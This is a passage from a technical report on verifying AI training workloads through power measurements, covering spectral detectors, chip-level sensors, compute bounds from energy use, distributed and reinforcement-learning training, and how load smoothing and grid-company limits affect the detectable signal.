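The detector's evaluation used no power data from a real facility. The training model has some indirect support. Ko and Zhu took its settings from published measurements and report that the resulting curves resemble a trace published by Google and measurements of chips and racks. Researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta reviewed the curves and told Ko and Zhu that the curves matched their experience, though this is expert opinion rather than a measurement. Ko and Zhu say they couldn't make a direct comparison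 because companies keep the data private.

The inference model has weaker support. Kimpson and colleagues say they didn't check it against measured power. They based its structure on how serving software works and chose the size of each fluctuation themselves.

Other research suggests that the model is wrong in two opposite ways. It probably makes inference too noisy. The standard deviation of its random fluctuation alone is 80% of the average computing load. Wilkins and colleagues, who based their simulation on measured servers, found 58% for one server and 13% for a group of 240. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the noise to make detection harder. A real site with thousands of servers would be quieter, so a training line would stand out more.

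But the model may also make inference too irregular. Wang and colleagues measured a repeating cycle on real chips when requests started and finished together, and the formula above can't produce one. Whether a whole site would show such a cycle depends on how closely its servers' power use rises and falls together, which Wilkins and colleagues treat as one of the main factors in a site's load. If many servers did synchronize, the false-alarm rate would exceed 1% by an unknown amount.

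Researchers could test part of this now by running the detector on the raw power curves that Wang and colleagues published from their inference runs, both individually and added together. The curves were recorded every 100 milliseconds, five times as often as the detector requires. The test would show whether ordinary inference ever triggers the detector, but the result would still depend on an assumption about how the servers' timing is related.

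The evidence also lacks a recording of a real training job made from outside the building. Measuring a single chip can't replace one, because a single chip has no other chips to wait for. On one A100 drawing 370 watts, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power by only about 0.4%. They plan to measure several chips with an external meter but didn't have the equipment.

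### Sensors closer to the chips

Researchers have tested detectors on real hardware, but with sensors on or inside individual chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, at ten million samples a second, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. Always guessing the most common class would have been 55% accurate.

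The most useful clue was the chip's weight update, which happens in training but not in inference. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the chip's memory to limit the speed of this step, so the arithmetic units are less busy and the current briefly becomes quieter.

This clue probably won't reach a site's meter. The probe can't register changes slower than 34 Hz, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz. Server power supplies remove most changes faster than about 30 Hz before they reach the grid. The probe and the site meter therefore record almost entirely different parts of the signal, so the 97% result is weak evidence of what a site meter could achieve.

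*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes a classifier that reads nine counters inside the chip once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The classifier correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second windows. It recognized 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

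One reading per second is enough here because memory use and data traffic also differ between training and inference, but a site meter records only power. The classifier also needs examples from suitable hardware. It worked on a data center chip that was not in its examples when it had learned from the eight other chip models, but when it had learned from a single consumer chip, its accuracy on data center chips often fell below 50%.

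A false-positive rate of 3% is high for a large site, because the classifier would flag about 300 of every 10,000 chips running only inference in any 30-second window. An inspector would have to combine readings over time and across chips, as Kimpson and colleagues do with windows. The results also hold only if the counters are genuine, which the researchers say would require a tamper-resistant way to read them, signed data, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

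Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current of one H200 while it ran the workload its operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different. Scher and Thiergart proposed a similar baseline check in 2024.

The model learned only from recordings of idle time and inference, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. Kimpson also embedded 188 short training episodes, some only five seconds long, in inference recordings. The monitor found all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

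The monitor can fail if its reference recordings are poorly chosen. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so an inspector would notice the mistake at once. A subtler mistake did more harm in one test, where the model learned from only one kind of inference but the recordings that set its alarm threshold also included idle time. The unfamiliar idle recordings pushed the threshold so high that the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. An inspector could discover this by running known training on the chip, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of it.

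| Detector | Sensor | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | One meter for the site, at least 2 readings a second | Simulated sites | At least 96% of training windows caught, with 1% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one chip | 930 recordings of one H200 | 97% accuracy over three classes |
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Nine counters inside each chip | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false positives |
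| Kimpson | Current probe on one chip | 23.4 hours of one H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows caught, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours |

The percentages are similar, but the first is for a whole site that no one has measured, and the other three are for individual chips in a laboratory. The chip-level sensors also require an inspector to have physical access or the owner's cooperation, which the site meter was supposed to make unnecessary.

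### How much computation the energy allows

A line in the spectrum can suggest that a site is training, but it doesn't indicate how much computation the job uses. Kimpson and colleagues showed in their other 2026 paper that total energy sets only a loose limit on that amount.

They express the limit as $\beta$, the largest amount of undeclared computation that the meter can't rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the same period:

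$$\beta=\min\left[\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{u}}}+\frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{u}}\,C_{\max}},\;\;(1-h)\,\gamma\right]$$

The declared work fills a share $h$ of the machine's capacity $C_{\max}$, and each of its operations uses between $r_{\text{lo}}$ and $r_{\text{hi}}$ of energy. The least energy an undeclared operation can use is $r_{\text{u}}$, $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything except computing, and $\gamma$ allows for undeclared work in a faster number format. The first expression is the energy that the inspector can't account for, converted into operations. The second is the machine time left over from the declared work.

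On an A100, an operation in the declared format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the numbers being multiplied. The undeclared operation that used the least energy took 0.51 picojoules. As the declared work fills more of the machine, the unexplained energy grows but the time left shrinks. The worst case therefore occurs when the declared work fills 42% of the machine, where the expressions for energy and time both give 1.16.

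An inspector can tighten the limit $\beta$ from 1.16 to 0.34 by re-running the declared work and measuring the energy it uses. This works only if the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed, because the voltage, and therefore the energy per operation, changes with the clock. There is no reliable way yet to observe the clock from outside, and without it the limit stays near 1.

If the inspector also assumes that any undeclared work resembles the language-model calculations the team measured, which use at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, the limit drops to 0.071. A tighter estimate of the chip's idle power lowers it to 0.059. Uncertainty about idle power accounts for about 70% of what remains, so measuring idle power on site could halve the limit.

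These figures come from the energy counters built into individual A100s. A site meter would add uncertainty about cooling and conversion losses, and Kimpson and colleagues give no version of the formula for a site with many chips.

If the matched test, which hid 0.41 of a machine's capacity, carried over to a site, ten thousand A100s could hide roughly $10^{25}$ operations over 90 days, out of a peak capacity of about $2.4\times10^{25}$. That is the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Some of the low-power operations in that total would be useless for training, so the amount of hidden training is probably smaller. Even so, a power record that clearly showed a training cycle wouldn't be enough to determine whether the job was above or below the threshold.

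## Does the signal survive in shared buildings and in runs that synchronize less often?

A training job in a colocation building shares its utility meter with other customers' servers and the cooling plant. Those loads can completely hide the job on a billing record. They interfere much less in a spectrum, because a steady load of any size adds nothing at 0.4 Hz. Detecting the job in a spectrum depends on how strongly the other loads fluctuate at the job's frequency.

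### A 3 MW job in a 20 MW building

Suppose a building draws 20 MW, and one tenant uses 3 MW of it to train a model. Each iteration takes 2.5 seconds, including 2 seconds of computing. At 8.4 kW per eight-chip server, the job uses about 2,900 H100s. Ko and Zhu attribute 40% to 50% of a data center's electricity to cooling, networking and storage, so this example allots them 8 MW. The other 9 MW powers 18,000 ordinary servers at 500 watts each.

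The smallest published estimate of the power drop in each iteration is 210 watts per chip, which makes the job's load swing by 0.6 MW. That is only 3% of the building's load, and the strongest spectral line has an amplitude of about 220 kW. If each ordinary server's power has a standard deviation of 100 watts from second to second, and the servers vary independently, the combined power of all 18,000 has a standard deviation of only 13 kW, mostly at frequencies other than 0.4 Hz.

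The other loads would have to fluctuate far more than this to hide the job. Kimpson and colleagues' detector divides the spectrum into steps of 1/16 Hz. If the other fluctuations spread evenly from 0 to 4 Hz, 1/64 of their variance falls in the same step as the line. They match the job's variance in that step only when their total standard deviation reaches about 1.3 MW, nearly 100 times the figure above. If each chip's power drops by 560 watts, their standard deviation would have to reach about 3.4 MW.

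Cooling equipment changes its power in larger but infrequent jumps. When a 0.5 MW chiller starts, the one-time jump contributes about an eighth as much at 0.4 Hz as the training line does in the same 16 seconds.

Other tenants' AI servers are a more serious problem because their power draw can also be periodic. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, computed spectra from five public power records of single servers. The inference records had a distinct peak at a period of about 0.75 seconds (1.3 Hz), inside the band the detector searches for training. The peak is weak, since changes faster than one second made up less than 1% of the variance in chip power.

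If the inference servers' timing is unrelated, adding more of them doesn't make this peak less distinct, because the peak and the irregular fluctuations around it both grow with the square root of the number of servers. Servers that run different models would blur the peak, and Xie and colleagues expect the pattern to change with the model, the serving software and the hardware. A building full of identical inference servers might still have a faint peak near 1.3 Hz without any training.

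### How small a share can the detector find?

Kimpson and colleagues tested the effect of sharing a building by lowering the main training run's share of the simulated load, excluding a constant overhead, in steps from 90% to 20%. At every share, the detector found training in all 200 five-minute records.

This result is only limited evidence for a colocation building, because the rest of the simulated load was also training. As the main run's share fell, four smaller training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs made up the difference. When the main run had 20% of the load, each of the other eight jobs had 10%. Power dropped by 80% in each fine-tuning cycle, compared with 30% in the main run. Each fine-tuning job therefore swung by about 8% of the load, more than the main run's 6%, and some of the detections may have come from a fine-tuning job's line. The test shows that a mixture of training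 jobs still looks like training, but it doesn't cover web servers or cooling plant.

In a smaller test that comes closer to a shared building, Kimpson and colleagues mixed a training run with an equal amount of unrelated work, and all three of their classifiers detected the run. Training made up half of the metered load in that test, far more than the 15% in the colocation example. The arithmetic above, which depends on assumed fluctuations, suggests that 15% would be enough. A better test would add a simulated training job to fast power recordings from an ordinary colocation site, but nobody seems to have published one.

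### Several training jobs on one meter

Independent jobs usually have different iteration frequencies, so four 3 MW jobs would usually produce four sets of spectral lines, each a quarter as high as the lines of a single 12 MW job with the same depth of cycle. An analyst could count the jobs if their frequencies were far enough apart, but the first line of a job at 0.8 Hz would overlap the second line of a job at 0.4 Hz.

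Whether a site runs one large job or several small ones matters for rules that apply only above a certain amount of computation. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a site may be allowed to fine-tune models or run small training jobs, and these would also trigger the detector.

Over minutes and hours, a mixed site's load can be smoother than the individual loads that make it up. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) examines sites that run inference and queued batch jobs on the same chips. As the share of inference rises, overall variability falls and then rises, while short ramps grow and then shrink. An unusually smooth interval record therefore doesn't show that a site does little training.

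### Training across sites that rarely exchange results

A company can also divide one training run among several sites. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which each site trains its own full copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. This greatly reduces the traffic between sites, which may be linked only by an ordinary internet connection.

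Training remains synchronous inside each site because the chips that share a copy of the model still exchange data at every step over the fast local network. If a run divides 50,000 H100s among five sites, each site's power swings by 5.6 MW instead of 28 MW, but the swing is the same share of the site's power. A meter at any one site can therefore show the cycle as clearly as if the whole run were there.

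Power swings at different sites don't necessarily line up. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a model on eight groups of Google's chips, with four groups of each of two chip types, and the slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest. If one site cycles at 0.40 Hz and another at 0.33 Hz, their swings drift in and out of step about every 14 seconds. Sites can also exchange results at every step, which *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes as feasible and sometimes optimal. They would then share one iteration frequency, and sensors at two sites could reveal the connection.

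The published runs over the internet used very small sites with slow steps. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model of 10 billion weights on up to 14 servers across three continents. Each server worked alone for about 38 minutes between exchanges. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of 72 billion weights with up to 20 participants at a time, and compares the timing with INTELLECT-1 and an earlier run with 8 billion weights.

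The last column below shows the estimated drop in a 15-minute meter reading due to the exchanges, assuming power falls to 25% during an exchange. That is the highest idle floor that *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* gives for a facility.

| Run | Chips per site | Time per step | Steps between exchanges | Exchange | Effect on a 15-minute reading (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 8 H100s | 23 s | 100 | 1–8 minutes | 5–42% lower |
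| 8-billion-weight run | 8 H200s | 9 s | 30 | 12 s | About 3% lower in every reading |
| Covenant-72B | 8 B200s | 40 s | 30 | 70 s | About 6% lower |

Synchronizing less often could therefore make training easier to notice on a billing meter. If a large site followed INTELLECT-1's schedule, its power would drop sharply for minutes at a time about every 45 minutes. All the sites in the run would pause together, so an analyst with records from several sites could look for simultaneous dips. *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (2026) similarly proposes using the correlation between facilities' power to judge whether their loads move together. It also finds that the time needed to judge this depends on how long each phase of the load lasts.

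Steps of 9 to 40 seconds correspond to 0.025 to 0.11 Hz, well below the detector's 0.3 Hz limit. Xie and colleagues also found steps of 10 to 13 seconds in their single-server training records. A detector for such runs would need longer records but could use a much slower meter, since one reading every five seconds gives eight readings in a 40-second step. A site with thousands of chips would probably finish each step faster, so these frequencies may be a poor guide to a large run.

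Newer methods remove the pause. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard and colleagues split the model into 24 pieces, and the sites exchange one at every step. Each group first copies its weights to the servers' main memory, so its chips can keep training while the data travels. The paper's simulations suggest that training during the transfer gets easier as models grow, because longer steps leave more time to send the data. With such a method, the exchange should leave no visible dip, and only the cycle within each site should remain.

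### Asynchronous training inside one site

In the method of Douillard and colleagues, groups of chips never wait for each other. An operator could put several of these groups in one building, which would weaken the site's signature because only chips in the same group would raise and lower their power together. The estimates below are for a site with 50,000 chips, using the earlier lockstep example in which a chip alternates between 700 and 140 watts.

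| How the chips keep time | Standard deviation of the site's power | Share of average power |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 50,000 | 11 MW | 38% |
| 8 groups of 6,250 | 4 MW | 13% |
| 50 groups of 1,000 | 1.6 MW | 5% |
| Every chip independent | 0.05 MW | 0.2% |

The last row is unrealistic for a large model because the chips holding one copy of it have to work together. Eight groups would still produce clear lines, each an eighth as high as the line of a single group. If the groups ran at slightly different speeds, the lines would merge into a broader hump.

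Asynchronous training would also remove much of the evidence from an interval meter. With eight independent groups, a failed chip would stop only an eighth of the load instead of the whole job. Operators have a practical reason to want this, because in a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a single synchronous job that could continue on its remaining chips. The models in these experiments had at most 9 billion weights, so it is unclear how soon the largest training runs will use the method.

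The only detector test on an asynchronous run is weak evidence about a real asynchronous site. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one job whose iteration frequency varied widely and whose timing shifted at random. Their classifiers detected it in 47% to 100% of records, depending on the classifier. But all the simulated chips followed the same irregular rhythm, whereas a real asynchronous site would have several rhythms at once. They say their tests did not cover runs without synchronous iterations.

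### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning alternates between inference and training. In each round, the model writes answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and a training phase adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Developers use this method to improve models' reasoning after the main training run.

In reinforcement learning, writing answers can take most of each training round. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed 60 rounds with a 32-billion-parameter model. Writing took 49% of the time, or 58% when the answers were longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a share above 95% when answers could run to 32,000 tokens or more. For a model of the same size as Gholipour et al.'s, *SortedRL* (2026) puts the writing phase at 15 to 20 minutes. If writing takes 58% of the round, as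 in the longer-answer runs, a full round lasts about half an hour. One-minute power readings would show this cycle clearly if the writing phase drew a different amount of power from the rest of the round, but 15-minute readings would barely show it.

A site's power should also follow a distinctive pattern, falling as the writing phase goes on and recovering when training begins. Training can't start until the longest answer is complete, so chips that finish early have to wait. In measurements from *History Rhymes*, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the phase.

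The one-second rhythm of ordinary training may be almost absent in reinforcement learning. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, put all the answers from a round into one training batch, so the weights change only once per round. The chips would then pause to combine their results once every several minutes. If the training phase lasted only one minute in 20, a detector that scores five minutes at a time would also have little training activity to measure.

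The depth of the slow cycle depends on how the operator arranges the chips. The same chips can alternate between writing and training, or separate groups can do each job and wait for each other. Sharma and colleagues found that waiting chips normally keep running near their top clock speed. In tests with separate groups of H100s, slowing the chips only while they waited saved about 8% to 13% of the energy. An operator who did this to save money would also make the dips deeper and easier to see.

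Asynchronous reinforcement learning can fill the dips in power because one group of chips generates answers continuously while another trains on answers from slightly older versions of the model. *CTRL* (2026) runs both tasks on the same chips at once. Generating answers could keep the chips busy during pauses in training, which should flatten the site's power draw, but there are no published site-level measurements to check this.

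Sharma and colleagues came closest to measuring the power use of these newer kinds of training. They read the energy counters of up to 80 chips every 0.2 seconds but left out processors, networking and cooling. The reports on INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and the decoupled method give timings but no power records. Each site in an internet-based run may be a single server, so a participant in the next one could fill part of this gap cheaply. One external meter on the server's electrical supply would record both the training steps and the exchanges between sites.

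## How much of the signal is left after operators smooth their load?

The estimates so far mostly assume that a site's grid connection carries the full swing in its chips' power draw. Operators and chip makers are trying to reduce the swing that reaches the grid, for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Their methods can shrink it by anywhere from half to more than 95%, but nearly all of them preserve its rhythm.

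### Why operators smooth their load

Power plants can't follow the swings of a large training job. A modern 200 MW gas turbine may manage a change of only 0.5 MW per second, according to Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*. They report that a 40 MW cluster's power fell at up to 193.7 MW per second after a fault, fast enough to go from full load to zero in about a fifth of a second. In some areas, they add, a new data center may not get approval unless its owner accepts strict limits on how fast its power draw changes.

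Regular swings cause a separate problem, because parts of the grid have natural frequencies at which small, repeated pushes can build into a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues describe three ranges. Below 1 Hz, distant groups of generators oscillate against each other over long transmission lines. Between 1 and 2.5 Hz, neighboring generators oscillate against each other. Above about 7 Hz, sections of a turbine's shaft twist against each other, which can fatigue or break the steel. Most training iterations repeat at frequencies in the lowest range, and the faster ripple within an iteration can reach the shaft range.

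There is little direct evidence of damage to generators so far. Choukse and colleagues cite a 2019 incident in which a faulty generating unit in Florida drove an oscillation of about 200 MW until operators took it out of service. The incident caused no serious disruption. Jensen and colleagues probably describe the same event in the EasyRider paper, but they attribute it to a load that oscillated at 0.25 Hz and report damage to generators hundreds of miles away. The two accounts conflict on the cause and the harm, so the event is weak evidence that a load can damage distant machines.

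Owners also seem to have reason to protect their own equipment, since Malik reports worn batteries, generators and cooling plant at AI sites. Peaks also add to the cost of building a site. In the earlier example of 50,000 H100s, the chips average 29.4 MW but peak at 35 MW, so the equipment that feeds them has to be about a fifth larger than the average load requires.

### Filling the pauses with extra work

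An operator can keep power up by running extra computation on chips while they wait. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each chip's activity and starts large matrix multiplications when it drops below a set level. The chips don't report activity separately for each program, so Firefly has to pause periodically to check whether the training job has resumed.

Firefly could hold a chip at up to 100% of its thermal design power while slowing training by less than 5%. It used a considerable number of processor cores because it reads power data every millisecond. Its filler workload and the training job share a context on the chip, so a fault in one can crash the other.

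Nvidia built a similar function into its GB200 chips. The owner sets a minimum power, a limit on how fast power may rise or fall, and how long a chip stays at the minimum after its work stops. The minimum can't exceed 90% of thermal design power, and brief peaks still reach at least 110%, so a chip's power can vary by 20% of its thermal design power. Choukse and colleagues conclude that a 100 MW job couldn't keep its power swings within a 10 MW limit this way. But the racks' power supplies should normally absorb such short peaks, which would leave a swing of about 10% at the meter.

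A simulated 90% power floor raised energy use on the production trace by 10.5%. The increase depends on how long the chips spend at low power. The table applies floors to the example of 50,000 H100s, which spend 80% of each 2.5-second iteration at 700 watts and the rest at 140 watts. Nvidia introduced the power-floor feature only with the GB200.

| Minimum power | Power during communication | Swing | Extra energy |
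|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 W | 28 MW | 0% |
| 65% | 455 W | 12 MW | 11% |
| 90% | 630 W | 3.5 MW | 17% |
| 100% (filler software) | 700 W | Close to 0 | 19% |

At 10 cents per kWh, the 90% floor would cost about $4.3 million a year in extra electricity. Smoothing also wears down the hardware, so the GB200 has a built-in lifetime counter for the feature. Choukse and colleagues expect the feature to last a reasonable time compared with a chip's usual five years, but they had no long-term data from training jobs.

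### Storing energy between the phases

A battery or capacitor can charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute, so the grid supplies something close to the average. The energy it has to store in each iteration is

$$E=\Delta P\,D\,(1-D)\,T$$

where $\Delta P$ is the swing, $D$ the share of the iteration spent computing and $T$ the iteration's length. For the 50,000-chip example, this gives 28 MW × 0.8 × 0.2 × 2.5 seconds, or 11.2 megajoules. That is 3.1 kWh, a small fraction of an electric car's battery. The storage must absorb 22 MW during each half-second pause, however, so its size depends on power much more than on energy.

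Smoothing the drop when a job stops takes far more storage than smoothing the regular cycle. If the example's chips fall from their average power to idle and the power drawn from the grid declines with a time constant of ten seconds, the batteries must absorb about 72 kWh. Choukse and colleagues consider it poor value to size storage for such rare events. They recommend using chip power floors for starts and stops, and storage in the racks for the regular cycle.

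EasyRider, from a team at Stanford, puts a battery and a filter between each rack and the building's supply. Sensors detect a change in the rack's power, and the battery covers the change at first and then hands it over to the grid gradually. The design has one main setting, $\beta$, the largest change per second as a fraction of the rack's rated power. By its control equation, the fraction of a swing at frequency $f$ that reaches the grid is

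$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\beta^2+(2\pi f)^2}}$$

The team used a $\beta$ of 0.1 per second, at which the battery lets through 1.6% of a 1 Hz swing, 4% of a 0.4 Hz swing and 16% of a 0.1 Hz swing. A third of the swing in the production trace's 22-second cycle would still reach the grid, because the battery smooths slow changes less.

The parts for the 10 kW prototype cost about $3,500, or 35 cents per watt. At that price, a system for the example's 35 MW would cost about $12 million, nearly as much as three years of the electricity that a 90% floor wastes. In a test, EasyRider used 19% less energy than filler software, largely because the filler needed a warm-up period. A run that lasts weeks needs only one warm-up, so I expect a smaller saving. The team's aging model predicts that the battery would last about 60 years on one measured H100 trace and about a decade with deeper, more frequent swings.

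Filler software and chip power floors need no new equipment, and Choukse and colleagues describe both as readily available on the latest hardware. Storage is at an earlier stage. Nvidia's GB300 racks include capacitors, but these smooth changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds, far shorter than a half-second pause. Jensen and colleagues show how their 2026 filter could limit the 40 MW cluster's load changes to 2 MW per second, but the hardware they tested handles 10 kW, one four-thousandth of the cluster's load. Cheerla found that researchers have mostly evaluated proposed remedies on unvalidated facility models. None of these papers reports how many sites run with smoothing switched on, so the share of today's training load that reaches the grid unsmoothed is unknown.

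### What grid companies allow

Limits on repeated load swings differ widely. Chatterjee and colleagues summarize four sets of limits, and Cheerla reports those of Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States. The last two columns below estimate what each set would allow for a job that has an iteration frequency of 0.4 Hz and computes for 80% of each iteration. These estimates assume that limits on the spectrum apply to the amplitude of each line.

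| Grid company | Limit | Largest swing at 0.4 Hz (est.) | Strongest line (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Transmission Company (ATC) | 25 MW within 5 seconds, and from peak to trough above 0.1 Hz | 25 MW | 9.4 MW |
| ERCOT | No repeated change of more than 10 MW within 5 seconds | 10 MW | 3.7 MW |
| Southern Company | 10 MW in each 0.1 Hz step from 0.1 to 5 Hz; 2.5 MW from 5 to 55 Hz | 27 MW | 10 MW |
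| Long Island Power Authority | From 1 to 5 Hz, 10 MW in two neighboring steps and 20 MW in total; from 5 to 55 Hz, 3.5 MW in two neighboring steps | About 30 MW | About 11 MW |
| Alberta's grid operator | 16 kW per 100 milliseconds; ±160 kW at higher frequencies | 0.2 MW | 0.08 MW |

The Long Island limits start at 1 Hz, so they restrict a 0.4 Hz line only through its harmonics. An operator who made the power changes more gradual could shrink the harmonics and keep a larger swing.

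Alberta's limit is far stricter than the others. It allows power to change by at most 16 kW every 100 milliseconds, so power can rise by only 200 kW in half of a 2.5-second cycle. Chatterjee and colleagues took the figures from a 2025 document, and the figures may have changed when Alberta finalized its requirements in June 2026. The operator may also adjust them after studying a particular site.

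ATC, which owns transmission lines in the upper Midwest, limits load swings because repeated swings can fatigue or break the shafts of nearby turbines and make the network less stable, according to its *Load Interconnection Guide* (2025). The limit is in ATC's separate planning criteria, and ESIG's slide presentation *Large Loads Requirement Philosophy* (2025) gives it as less than 25 MW over any five seconds. Customers must confirm in writing that they will meet the criteria. Those that can't must pay for further studies and any upgrades the studies call for. A site could therefore exceed 25 MW if the studies found no harm, but they could also lead to a lower limit.

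Southern Company chose its 0.1 to 5 Hz band to cover oscillations between generators and its 5 to 55 Hz band to cover risks to generator shafts (Fuller, 2026, *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective*).

These rules are still changing. In April 2026, Chatterjee and colleagues called the limits they had collected preliminary. ESIG's *Large Load Performance Requirements*, a table of rules from several countries, lists those of ATC, Alberta and Southern Company as final and California's as a draft. In *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads*, Gupta and Kekatos (2026) call existing limits sparse and largely inconsistent, even among utilities in the same region. They propose calculating the allowed size of each harmonic from how the surrounding grid behaves, which would permit larger swings at frequencies where the grid responds weakly.

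Without any smoothing, a 20 MW site with a 6 MW swing would meet every limit in the table except Alberta's. At 560 watts per chip, that swing corresponds to about 10,700 H100s. ATC's criteria might not apply, since the ESIG slides list them under the heading "Loads >200 MW".

Sites with deeper power swings have to start smoothing at a smaller size. With the theoretical swing of 34% to 49% of peak, a site would reach ERCOT's limit at 20 to 29 MW and ATC's at 51 to 74 MW. If the swing were only 10% to 15% of the site's size, as at the data center on Dominion's network, it would reach ERCOT's limit at 67 to 100 MW and ATC's at 167 to 250 MW.

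If a 300 MW site's power swung by the same 30% as the small site's, the swing would be 90 MW. The operator would have to remove 72% of it to meet ATC's limit and 89% to meet ERCOT's, which would still allow swings of 25 MW and 10 MW, respectively, at the site's iteration frequency.

### Would the remainder be detectable?

Linear smoothing, such as a simple battery filter, can't change the iteration frequency. In Gupta and Kekatos's model, the smoothed load repeats at the same frequency as the original. A power floor is nonlinear, but it cuts off the bottom of each dip in the same way every time, so the load still repeats at that frequency.

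Whether a detector can find the line depends on how much the site's other loads fluctuate. In the shared-building example, the other loads had to fluctuate by nearly six times the line's amplitude to match it in the same frequency step. By that ratio, hiding the 3.7 MW line that ERCOT's limit allows would take irregular fluctuations of about 21 MW, or 7% of a 300 MW site's load, and hiding the 9.4 MW line that ATC's limit allows would take 53 MW. The combined load of independent servers at a site that size should vary by less than 1%, so a site that did no more than meet either limit would still be easy to detect.

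EasyRider's filter would smooth the load more than either rule requires. It would cut the 90 MW swing to about 3.6 MW, but the remaining 1.3 MW line would still be well above what independent servers would produce.

Only Alberta's limit comes close to erasing the signal. The meter in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations had random errors of about 0.5% of the average load, or 1.5 MW at this site. At 20 readings a second, a 16-second frame would have about 120 kW of error in each frequency step, roughly twice the strength of the spectral line that Alberta allows. A five-minute record would reduce the error to 27 kW, but this would help only if the iteration frequency held steady.

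Storage also changes the background in a way that could mislead a detector. Most of a site's irregular fluctuations come from servers behind the same batteries, so a filter reduces them along with the line, which stands out about as well as before. But the filter removes a larger share of fast fluctuations than of slow ones. If the original fluctuations were equally strong at every frequency, EasyRider's filter would leave those at 0.3 Hz about ten times as strong, in spectral power, as those at 1 Hz.

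Kimpson and colleagues' detector flags frequencies whose power is well above the median of the band, so a site running only inference behind such batteries could trigger an alarm in every window even if its spectrum had no line. An inspector would need to know the filter's shape and correct for it, or set the threshold using records of smoothed inference.

The rules also leave gaps at low frequencies. Southern Company's band and ATC's limit on oscillations both start at 0.1 Hz, above the 0.045 Hz peak in the best-known production trace. ERCOT's rule covers changes within five seconds, so a load changing steadily at 2 MW per second could still fall by 22 MW in the first half of a 22-second cycle and recover in the second half.

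### What smoothing doesn't remove

Smoothing makes the load flatter from second to second, but it barely changes the shape of a billing meter's interval readings, which were already flat. Storage leaves the average load almost the same apart from its losses, while filler work raises it by 10% to 20%.

Long dips usually remain too. EasyRider spreads a change in grid power over about 30 seconds, so a three-minute checkpoint would still show up in a 15-minute reading. A power floor can hide such a dip if the owner sets the chips to hold that floor for several minutes after work stops, but the chips then draw nearly full power while doing no work.

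The full cycle also remains on the load side of the storage, because the servers' own power draw doesn't change. The location of the storage determines how hard the cycle is to measure. If a site has one large battery at its substation, a meter between the battery and each building would record the unsmoothed cycle. If every rack has its own battery, as Choukse and colleagues and the EasyRider team prefer, the power is already smoothed at the main switchboard, and an inspector would need sensors inside the racks.

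Another option is to measure the battery's current, since a battery that cancels a 0.4 Hz swing carries practically all of that swing. EasyRider's controller reads the battery's state only every five seconds, too slowly to follow the cycle, so someone would have to add a faster sensor.

An energy counter on the batteries would also provide a clue. In the 50,000-chip example, the batteries would take in and give back 3.1 kWh every 2.5 seconds, or about 107 MWh in each direction per day. A backup battery that waits for a power cut moves almost no energy. The daily total wouldn't distinguish training from other fluctuating work or from a battery used to trade on power prices, but it would show that something at the site changes its power constantly, even if the facility meter looks steady.

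Operators and utilities may record the cycle for their own purposes. Choukse and colleagues recommend that data centers monitor the spectrum of their power continuously and reduce the load if a dangerous frequency appears. ATC asks customers to record their net load in enough detail to check it against ATC's criteria, and to keep the data for 90 days. Checking a limit like Southern Company's requires calculating the strength of the load's swings in steps of 0.1 Hz, which would also reveal a training job's iteration frequency.
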